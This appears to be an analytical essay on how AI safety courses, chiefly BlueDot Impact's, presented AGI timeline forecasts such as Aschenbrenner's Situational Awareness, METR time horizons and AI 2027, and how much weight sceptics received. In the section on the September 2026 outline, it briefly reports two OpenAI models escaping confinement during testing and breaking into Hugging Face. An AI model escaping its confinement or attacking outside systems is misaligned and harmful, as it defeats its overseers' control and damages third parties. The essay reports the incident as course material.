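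Three sessions into the course, one participant wrote on a personal website that they had been struck by how inevitable escalation seemed. They described scenarios very like this one, including the theft by a hostile state, and raised their estimate of the chance of doom from 10% to 50%. This is one person's account, and they were unusual in having left their job to study AI safety. Their reasons also concerned what would happen after a release, so the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean they expected a release sooner.

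The 15-year vote came a week later. Fifteen years from March 2024 is 2039, one year before Cotra's revised median, so someone who accepted her forecast would have been almost exactly undecided. The large survey of AI researchers gave a 50% date of 2047 for machines that can do every task, so someone who relied on it would have leaned towards disagreeing. But participants voted by gut response, and the main readings gave them little evidence.

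### The readings that came with it

The surviving first-session reading list is from a later version of the course, so it may differ from what participants read in March. In that version, BlueDot Impact set two hours of main resources: an overview of AI and its impacts, three introductions to neural networks and language models, an illustrated history of recent progress kept from the 2023 list, and an article on why people are building AI systems. BlueDot had removed Alexander's essay and had not replaced it with another forecast. The survey of researchers and a paper on computing trends were optional, as was the reading on the intelligence explosion, which had been a main resource in 2023.

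BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) partly explains this. The March round began with a preparatory week on machine learning that had no discussion session, and participants kept confusing it with the icebreaker. In June BlueDot moved the essential parts into the first session and made room by moving some of that session's readings to the second. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, on what alignment is, includes five texts from the 2023 list for the first week, two of them as main resources. Alexander's essay isn't in that unit either, and BlueDot gave no reason for dropping it.

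Ngo had told participants in 2022 not to spend too much of their discussion on timelines, and BlueDot Impact's 2024 course went further. BlueDot summed up each unit in a guiding question. The first unit's question was how and why people might build future AI systems, and none of the eight teaching units had a question about when. But the last of those units was about how participants could contribute, which is hard to decide without some view on timing.

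The optional readings could have filled the gap, but hardly anyone opened them. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that it was rare for more than 20 participants to read any given further resource, on a course whose participants submitted over 6,000 ratings of the core ones. BlueDot Impact (2024) heard much the same in interviews with people from the June round, nearly all of whom had completed the required readings. Many had looked for other material online, though, so some may well have come across *Situational Awareness* that summer without anyone assigning it.

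### What BlueDot learned from the first two rounds

Jones reports that participants in the new course gave the core resources an average rating of 4.35 out of 5, and that 74% came to the last discussion before the project phase, up from an estimated 44% in 2023. Most participants found the role-play engaging. Some doubted that the scenario was realistic, and BlueDot changed parts of it and gave facilitators more help with answering questions.

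The votes worked less well. In the first cohorts to try the activities, participants agreed too much, so BlueDot tested more controversial statements during the week. Jones doesn't give the results for the 15-year statement. If most participants took the same side, the pairs would have had little to argue about.

BlueDot Impact was most dissatisfied with the second session of the June round, the only one whose resources averaged 4 out of 5 or less. Some facilitators said the course was not clear enough about its focus on catastrophic risks, and BlueDot agreed. It said participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of such risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should be motivated to work on.

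BlueDot was open about this aim. It ran the course to get more people with the motivation, skills and context to work on the problem, and judged itself on all three. The complaint that EA groups steered students without saying so therefore applies less to BlueDot. But on this measure, a participant who understands the argument about catastrophe and remains unpersuaded looks similar to one who didn't understand it.

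Among the people BlueDot Impact interviewed, as many thought the course spent too long on distant risks as thought it spent too long on near ones. Those who wanted less on distant risks said these risks sounded like science fiction. Nobody who had dropped out answered the invitation to be interviewed, so the split among everyone who started the course is unknown.

By 2025 BlueDot was also offering a five-day course for up to 20 people. In *Intro to Transformative AI* (2025), BlueDot Impact told applicants that the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and the need for capable people, were evolving "at unprecedented speed". This is a stronger claim than "in your lifetime" and needs a forecast to support it.

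### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he was fired for asking outside experts about a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, so he stood to gain if investors believed him. That is a reason to check his calculation, and readers can do so because he mostly uses public estimates.

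Aschenbrenner measures growth in "effective compute", the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. His unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. A new algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation adds one OOM, as does training with ten times as much computation. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his predictions, calls counting OOMs his "signature analytical move".

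Aschenbrenner starts with the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models of 2019 and 2023. GPT-4 took roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he adds one or two OOMs for better algorithms. He then estimates the further gains by the end of 2027.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
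| Computation | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" (not in the total) | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner's best guess assumes that computation and algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a factor of a little over three, for a total of about one OOM a year. The 4.75 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 therefore give 4.75 OOMs, or a factor of about 56,000, which he rounds up to 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a laboratory with five more OOMs could train an equivalent model in about a minute.

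Cotra's original growth rate of 3.6 times a year is 0.56 OOMs a year, and at that rate the same five OOMs would take nine years. This accounts for a good part of the difference between the two forecasts. The rest comes from how many OOMs each thinks are needed. Cotra compared models with brains and evolution, whereas Aschenbrenner compares them with earlier models.

*Situational Awareness* compares GPT-2, which wrote like a preschooler, with GPT-4, which could do the work of a smart high-school student. It argues that if five OOMs produced that jump, another five should produce a similar one, from a smart high-school student to someone with a doctorate, or better.

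Aschenbrenner also expects gains from what he calls unhobbling, meaning changes that let people use abilities a model already has. A chatbot in 2024 answered more or less immediately, without working through the problem first. It also couldn't operate a computer and had no information about the company it was supposed to be helping. One of his examples of what such changes had already achieved is METR's finding that GPT-4 without any refinement completed 5% of a set of tasks that require acting independently, while the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and better tools and further training raised this to nearly 40%.

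He expects the biggest gain to come from giving models more time to think. At the time, a model could use a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) coherently, which amounts to a few minutes of thought at a human pace of about 100 tokens a minute. Millions of tokens would amount to months. One study of the board game Hex found that using 1.2 OOMs more computation to choose moves helped about as much as one OOM more training. He has no measurements showing that language models are similar, but if they were, four OOMs more thinking would help about as much as three OOMs more training, well over half of the projected increase.

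### The weakest step

Two months after *Situational Awareness* was published, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner devotes several pages to one of them, an assumption about the supply of training text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and removing duplicates from a large copy of the internet left only about 30 trillion. Training on the same text again helps at first, but after about 16 repetitions it adds almost nothing.

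Aschenbrenner answers that models learn inefficiently from text. A person learning from a difficult maths textbook reads a couple of pages, thinks, tries the exercises, fails and tries again, while a model in training skims the whole book once. AlphaGo first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. Aschenbrenner guesses that researchers will find something comparable for language, but he admits there is "a very real chance things stall out".

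A shortage of text could keep the total below five OOMs. It is even less certain what a model could do after a gain of five OOMs. More effective compute reliably improves test scores, but nobody has measured how many OOMs separate a model that passes school exams from one that can do a researcher's job. The school ages are an analogy fitted to a single jump, and they are based mainly on tasks that people find hard, such as exams. GPT-4 beat most students on exams but couldn't do a week's work unsupervised, as most people with ordinary jobs can.

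At one OOM a year, a model five OOMs beyond GPT-4 arrives in March 2028. If growth is a fifth slower, it arrives in June 2029, about 15 months later. If a model needs eight OOMs to be a competent AI researcher, the date is 2031 even if growth never slows, and mid-2034 if the growth rate halves after 2027 because the next tenfold increase in spending is too expensive. An error of three OOMs is easy to make in a loose analogy, and it would delay the date by three to six years.

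Unhobbling may or may not make up the difference. Aschenbrenner can't put it on the same scale as the other factors, so a reader who thinks AGI needs eight OOMs and one who thinks it needs five can both find support in the essay.

Aschenbrenner also doesn't make clear how likely he thinks AGI by 2027 is. He calls it "strikingly plausible", later says that "we are on course" for it, and then warns that "the error bars are large". A student could take that to mean 20% or 70%, depending on which phrase they remember. His definition of AGI also varies a little. In one place it is a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and in another it is one that could automate practically every job that people can do remotely. The second definition also covers jobs such as law and accounting, so a system could meet the first years earlier.

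For the rest of his argument he needs only the AI researcher.

### From AGI to superintelligence in a year

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, his second chapter, Aschenbrenner assumes that AI can do AI research by the end of 2027 and asks what happens next. A leading laboratory has a few hundred researchers, who improve algorithms by about half an order of magnitude a year. He estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers day and night, and soon at many times human speed. If this made progress only ten times faster, the laboratory would make a decade of progress, or five orders of magnitude, in one year. He compares this to another jump from preschooler to high-school student, starting from a system already as good as the best experts.

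A tenfold speed-up from about a million times the research effort may not be a cautious estimate, because some parts of research don't go faster with more researchers. If AI makes 70% of the work on a project instantaneous and the other 30% takes as long as before, research is only 3.3 times faster. To get a tenfold speed-up, AI has to eliminate 90% of the original time.

Aschenbrenner considers waiting for experiments the most likely bottleneck, because the automated researchers would have no more computers than the humans did. But he argues that they would waste far less computation. Colleagues told him that a laboratory could use three to ten times less computation on most projects just by avoiding silly bugs, getting things right the first time and running only the most informative experiments. The automated researchers could also test ideas on small models, and every improvement they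 found would let them run more experiments.

He credits his friend James Bradbury with the best counter-argument he has heard. Universities already employ tens of thousands of machine learning researchers, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. If extra researchers were so valuable, we would expect these to have contributed more. The obvious explanation is that they lack the laboratories' computers, but someone who thinks computers are the bottleneck would say the same.

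Even if full automation takes longer, Aschenbrenner thinks the delay would be short. In his slower scenario, AI does part of a researcher's job in 2026 or 2027, the tenfold speed-up comes in 2028, and superintelligence follows by the end of the decade.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes a later step, arguing that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. This could be true, for example, if laboratories improve AI fastest at tasks they can score. A model can practise writing millions of programs because each one either passes its tests or fails, but a plan for running a country can't be scored that way. AI could then become superhuman at AI research while staying much closer to human level at other things.

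For a student, the dates in this chapter matter more than the mechanism. Someone who started a four-year degree in autumn 2024 would graduate in 2028, the year of the tenfold speed-up in the slower version. Under the timelines in the 2022 reading list, the same student would have had decades. But the chapter attaches no probability to its dates, so students couldn't work out how much of their degree to risk on them.

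### The race with China

In the later chapters, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military and economic advantage, that American laboratories protect their secrets so badly that they are practically handing them to the Chinese Communist Party, and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the problem of controlling systems much smarter than people is solvable, but that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion.

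*Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the EA Forum, says that if the government is about to take over AGI research, much of the work on regulating AI companies is misdirected. A student who accepted this might drop a plan to work on company regulation and look for a job in national security.

How much a lead matters depends heavily on whether there is an intelligence explosion. Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI analysis. Seven months of algorithmic progress is a factor of about two at the ordinary rate of half an OOM a year, but more than 800 at five OOMs a year. So someone who doubts the second chapter has much less reason to accept the urgency of the race. A race also leaves less time for safety work, which is a serious loss if the doubters are right.

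### The record to December 2026

Aschenbrenner's short-range predictions have held up well. He wrote that machines would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and by late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. He predicted growth of one OOM a year, which is almost exactly the 10.7 times a year in Alexander's review of biological anchors. He also predicted that chatbots would become agents that use computers and think for a long time before they answer, and they have.

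The deadline for Aschenbrenner's claim about AI researchers is still a year away. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is fast progress, but an agent that fails at about half of these tasks is not fully doing a researcher's job. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, only three months after Aschenbrenner's date.

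There are also early signs of the feedback he described. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This fits his slower version, in which partial automation comes first. A tenfold speed-up may not follow, since the last tenth of the work may be the hardest to automate.

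The government project hasn't appeared, though his deadline for it is also a year or two away. The leading American laboratories were still private companies in December 2026.

### Where courses assigned it

The clearest case is BlueDot Impact's course on the economics of transformative AI. Two of the four main resources in *Unit 2*, on projected AI progress, are Aschenbrenner's chapters on counting the OOMs and on the intelligence explosion. The list is undated, but it includes an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published in October 2024, so it dates from then or later. The two chapters fill 67 pages of the PDF, and BlueDot allowed 80 minutes for all four resources, so it probably didn't expect participants to read every page closely.

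The sceptical text, "Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve", was optional. If most participants skipped the optional readings, as they did on the alignment course, they read the case for AGI by 2027 but not the case against it. This omission was more serious than it had been in 2022 because the forecast date was much closer, so participants had less time to discover a mistake.

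Redwood Research used other parts of the essay in its *AI Futurism Reading List*, which comes from a 2026 strategy fellowship with up to eight hours of core reading a week. The week on timelines includes newer models of AI progress and none of Aschenbrenner's chapters. His essays III to V appear in the fourth week, on governance, as three hours of recommended reading, though the compiler was noticeably less confident about that week's choices. The list puts them alongside articles that fellows could use to question the race with China. These explain why China isn't about to overtake the West in computing power and that its 2017 national AI plan, contrary to a common belief, did not set a goal of building AGI.

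80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, also recommended the essay. Its *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) included both the essay and Ege Erdil's case for timelines of several decades. A later version, *10 essential resources for understanding advanced AI and its risks*, ranks the essay third and says that Aschenbrenner makes "a compelling case".

There is little evidence from campuses. Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a set of slides from November 2024 about the essay, but it comes from a university computing class, not an AI safety group. Many student groups took their readings from BlueDot's alignment course, but the lists for its first two units don't include the essay, even as optional reading. Individual groups may have added it, and members could easily have read it on their own, but there is no good reason to think it was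 standard reading in introductory courses.

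## BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, 2025 and 2026

One of the five units in BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course covers how fast AI is improving and how soon it might overtake people. In BlueDot's 2024 alignment course, participants voted on whether transformative AI would arrive within 15 years, but the main readings for the first sessions included no forecast. By July 2026, BlueDot was recommending AGI Strategy ahead of its other courses, and in December 2026 the course's page included the line "most people start here".

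The course is free and takes 25 hours, either in five days or over five weeks. For each unit, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join a facilitator and about eight others for a two-hour video call. Student groups can also run the course themselves, and BlueDot Impact has published advice for them, including a sample advertisement.

### Why BlueDot changed its courses

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. BlueDot Impact wrote the next year that o3's results in coding, maths and general reasoning had surprised even experts. BlueDot took the results as a sign that progress wasn't going to slow down, and decided that its courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming.

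Staff then interviewed more than 50 AI safety experts. They asked how soon AI would be capable enough to pose major risks, what it would cost to keep such systems under control, and how much evidence governments would need before they acted. BlueDot's summary doesn't give the experts' dates, but it reports that their strategies ranged from central government control of AI training to fully decentralised training, depending on whether they worried more about bad actors or concentrated power.

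BlueDot settled on "defence in depth", the principle of using several independent safeguards because any one may fail. Nuclear reactors, for example, have both containment vessels and backup cooling. For AI, BlueDot wanted treaty negotiators, chip security experts, biosecurity specialists and economists as well as machine learning researchers. Newcomers now start with strategy, probably because a technical alignment course would be a poor introduction for most of these people.

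BlueDot Impact also moved the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, the successors of AGISF, from their own website to its main one.

### The timeline readings in early 2026

In March 2026 BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* outline listed the unit on AI progress at just under three hours. The unit had three sessions, *Technical trends driving AI progress*, *Intelligence Explosion* and *Will AI progress accelerate even faster?* The reading lists below date from January, April and February respectively, so it is possible that no cohort had exactly this combination.

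| Session | Main readings | Optional readings |
|---|---|---|
| Technical trends | "The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy"; "Scaling: The State of Play in AI"; "Trends in AI: Training Costs and Diffusion Speed" | "What will AI look like in 2030?" |
| Intelligence explosion | "The Most Important Time in History Is Now"; "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence"; "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" | "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology"; "When Decades Become Days: Dissecting AI 2027"; "Lab vs. Life: Dissecting 'AI as Normal Technology'"; "Governance of superintelligence"; "A new Moore's Law for AI agents" |
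| Faster progress | "Unresolved debates about the future of AI"; "Why do people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive?"; "Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology" | "The case for multi-decade AI timelines"; "The implausibility of intelligence explosion"; "GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent" |

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote the essay on "long" timelines. She observes that people who used to think human-level AI was many decades away now often say 10 or 20 years, which the field has come to call a long timeline. Her argument applies even if readers don't expect AGI by 2027, because 10 or 20 years is still very little time for governments to prepare. But it is an argument about what people think, and experts may change their minds together because they read the same news. The shift isn't universal, either, since the median expert on the Forecasting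 Research Institute's panel still gives a later date than the "long" timelines Toner describes.

"The AI Revolution" is a 2015 essay by Tim Urban on his blog, Wait But Why. It explains how an AI that can improve itself might quickly go from human level to far beyond it. Urban cites a survey in which scientists' median estimate for AGI was 2040. He also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, which is close to the figure Cotra later used. The essay is still a clear introduction to the intelligence explosion, but Urban wrote it before modern language models, so it is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive.

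BlueDot's own *Why do people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the only main reading that sets out both sides of the timelines debate point by point. It uses OpenAI's definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Its case for short timelines is that AI keeps beating the tests people set for it, completes ever longer tasks, and may soon automate AI research. By 2030, developers could also train models with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

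Her first argument for long timelines is that the tests measure work that is easy to score, whereas real jobs involve conflicting feedback and context that is hard to give a model. Robots still can't reliably assemble furniture, and abilities that evolution took longest to produce may be the hardest to copy. She also questions the intelligence explosion. Automated researchers could work on algorithms, but they couldn't instantly produce more chips, and one study found that the biggest past algorithmic advances had depended on more computing power.

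Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the evidence doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, but reports that many people expect it either before 2030 or much later. Developers can't keep increasing their spending at the present rate, because a $1 trillion computing cluster would be close to the limit of what the American economy could sustain. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the chance of it arriving in any given year starts to fall.

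Her use of survey evidence favours short timelines. She reports that machine learning researchers' forecast for AGI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in the next one. But 2047 is when respondents expected AI to be able to do every task, and she leaves out their much later forecast for when it could do every occupation.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the recent case for short timelines comes from METR's time horizon. METR tests models on tasks of very different lengths. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three sets, covering small computer jobs, harder software engineering and machine learning research. People with the relevant skills attempt the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts is used as each task's length. METR then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get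 longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

A 12-hour horizon therefore means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The 12 hours refers to the person's time, and the model may finish much faster.

In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about one hour, and horizons had been doubling every seven months for six years. METR calculated that if this continued, AI would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon would have to double 7.4 times. At seven months per doubling, this would take 52 months, until the middle of 2029. But from 2024 the doubling time was closer to four months, and at that rate it would take 30 months, until August 2027.

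Progress since then has been closer to the faster rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her forecast from that January, when the best horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching a one-month horizon from there would take 3.8 more doublings, which would happen by May 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or by April 2028 if each takes seven.

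The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had succeeded at nearly every task in the set. METR (2026) had just increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which was still not many. At the faster rate, starting from 5.3 hours delays the one-month date to October 2027, and starting from 66 hours brings it forward to July 2026.

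### What could make the extrapolation wrong

Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) notes that METR disregards failed human attempts and has to estimate the length of tasks that nobody completed. Counting failures raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At four months per doubling, an error of 2.3 times shifts a date by only about five months, so errors in the length of the horizons matter much less than errors in their growth rate.

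The rate depends on whether each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that it is. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through the easy range in roughly 2023 and 2024, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. This distorts an extrapolation less if it starts at an hour.

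The trend could also slow as developers run out of easy gains. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error and is rewarded for success. Developers were able to increase this training very quickly while it took up a small part of their budgets. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a large part. Even so, according to the post, the current rate suggests a median of about three years to AGI.

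The largest gap in the argument is the step from software to other kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR drew its original tasks mostly from that kind of work. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours are a sensible common unit, since digging a canal, factoring an enormous number and persuading a president to end a war are hard for different reasons.

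METR has begun to test this. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new evaluations of AI produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful evaluations matters more for timelines, because designing them is part of AI research, which has to be automated before an intelligence explosion can start.

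Even a reliable trend wouldn't show which time horizon counts as AGI. METR notes in an appendix, highlighted by the blog emptysqua.re, that an AGI able to do every task an expert can would have an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so growth would have to speed up at some point, and nobody knows when.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the story, a leading American company automates all of its programming early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The group described itself as "highly uncertain" and hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality".

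In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. In July they raised the figure to around 75%. At 65%, the scenario's progression from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The group's own forecasts were already later than the scenario. The group's main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had brought these medians forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mostly because METR's horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo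 had also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one.

By August the group had doubts about this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group preferred to start from how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The group estimates how quickly that gain doubles, to 1, then 2, then 4, and extrapolates to the level expected of an automated coder. The new method made their timelines only slightly shorter.

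Their forecasts moved much further on 10 November, days after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

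That is a large revision to base on one estimate about one company. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI accounts for the same share throughout that range, its contribution is about 1.2 to 2.4 times. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling mistakes, though it doubted that any would change the conclusion. February's grade and November's five-month lead don't contradict each other, because progress can be behind the scenario on benchmarks and ahead of it on research speed.

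The size of the revisions may matter to students as much as the dates. Lifland's median for the automated coder moved by more than a year and a half between January and April. A student who chose a course of study to fit his January forecast would have had reason to reconsider before the academic year ended, and again in November.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into reliable products, and people have to learn to use them and reorganise their work around them. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rebuilt the factories around them, which took decades. Testing and regulation slow the process further in medicine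 and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

Hastings-Woodhouse makes a related argument that a data centre full of artificial geniuses might speed up science less than we would expect. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both described natural selection. When several people make the same discovery at about the same time, intelligence may not have been what was holding it back. The argument is only suggestive, because the missing ingredient may have been earlier discoveries, which AI could also help to make faster.

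An intelligence explosion inside one company would avoid most of these delays, because the company could use AI on its own research long before hospitals or law firms had adopted it. Authors from both sides discuss this in the common-ground piece. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger kind of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if people deployed it soon. They also accept that it may not arrive this decade. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and when anyone will build it, which makes the piece a good choice for a timelines session.

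In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AGI would transform society are really philosophical disagreements about the history of technology. This fits the argument about electric motors better than the argument about AI research, where measurements can change people's minds, as the November revision shows. Adoption can also be measured. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. That is very fast, though programmers are probably the profession most willing to try such a tool.

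### Forecasts in 2026

Participants who look for a date will find forecasts more than 20 years apart, but most of them are for different events.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
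| Ord | AI that could take over, makes half of all people permanently unemployable, or doubles the rate of technological progress | 50% by 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June | A product that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 50% by 2050, if it comes this century |

A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without being able to sell anything that outperforms the best lawyers, accountants and managers. The first and last forecasts in the table could therefore both be right, but only if office work were automated two decades after AI research. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the gap would be closer to a year or two. So most of the panel's experts must expect AI research to take much longer to automate, or doubt that automating it would speed up everything else.

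The panel's report came out five months before METR's estimate for Anthropic, and its experts may since have moved their dates forward.

### The revised outline of September 2026

By late September, BlueDot had rewritten much of the course. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* outline from that month begins with a unit on the race to AGI, which includes a session called "Responding to the Hugging Face incident". In July, two OpenAI models had escaped confinement during internal testing and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Toner (2026) called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out, and wrote that AI developers had long expected something like it. OpenAI published two technical reports in late August (Kahn, 2026), and BlueDot had a session ready within about a month.

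In 2024 participants had role-played a crisis at an invented company. A real incident is a better basis for discussion because participants can check what happened instead of trusting an author that it is plausible. It shows that AI can already do serious damage without anyone intending it. It is much weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do most human work, and it would help if facilitators treated the two questions separately.

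The second unit now covers the questions "What drives AI progress?", "What can increasingly capable AI systems do?" and "How could progress accelerate from here?" The last of these replaces "Will AI progress accelerate even faster?", which participants could have answered "no". Defence in depth, the idea BlueDot had planned its new courses around, no longer has a unit named after it. The fourth unit is about strategies for the transition to AGI and includes sessions called "Pacing and alternative strategies", "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation".

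A session for objections is an improvement, as is asking participants for their own assessment right afterwards. But participants reach the session after three units, or about 15 hours, on the race to AGI, the speed of progress and the ways AI could cause harm. The objections may also be more about BlueDot's strategies than its timelines, since they come in the unit on strategy.

### Whether sceptics get equal standing

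Of the nine main readings in the early 2026 lists, three were about technical trends, three suggested that very powerful AI could be close, and three were about the disagreement itself. None was mainly an argument for long timelines or against an intelligence explosion. The three texts of that kind were all optional readings in the same session. Ege Erdil, who argues for multi-decade timelines, doubts that AI could speed up its own progress very much without more computing power. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, argues that intelligence depends heavily on its surroundings and can't improve itself without limit. The third text is about why GPT-5 had not brought the capable agents that people had predicted.

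The other six optional readings are more balanced. They include separate explanations of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, and the common-ground piece appears again.

Sceptics' work made up a reasonable share of the whole list but a much smaller share of what BlueDot expected everyone to read. If AGI Strategy participants skip optional readings as often as alignment participants did in 2024, most of them know the sceptics' arguments only through summaries by non-sceptics and the joint piece that two sceptics helped to write. That is still more than participants got in 2022, when the only forecast in the core readings came with no critique.

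Requiring equal numbers of readings from each side would be a poor standard, because some sceptical texts go out of date. The agents that were missing when that essay was written had largely arrived by April 2026, so a participant who read only it would have had an outdated picture. Erdil's argument doesn't depend on what models could do in a particular year. BlueDot could make his piece a main reading in place of Urban's essay without lengthening the list.

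### The dates in the advertising

BlueDot also runs The Future of AI, a short course for people with no technical background, which participants take alone at their own pace. According to a 2025 listing, *The Future of AI Course*, participants would learn "why really powerful AI could arrive this decade". BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI* outline from May 2026 has sessions on the pace of progress and the path to AGI.

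The claim is easy to defend because it uses "could". Ord could agree with it, and so could someone who gives transformative AI only a 5% chance of arriving by 2030. But "why" implies that the reasons given will all be on one side. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact described the course on its *The Future of AI* page as covering where AI was going "over the next decade", which is a weaker claim.

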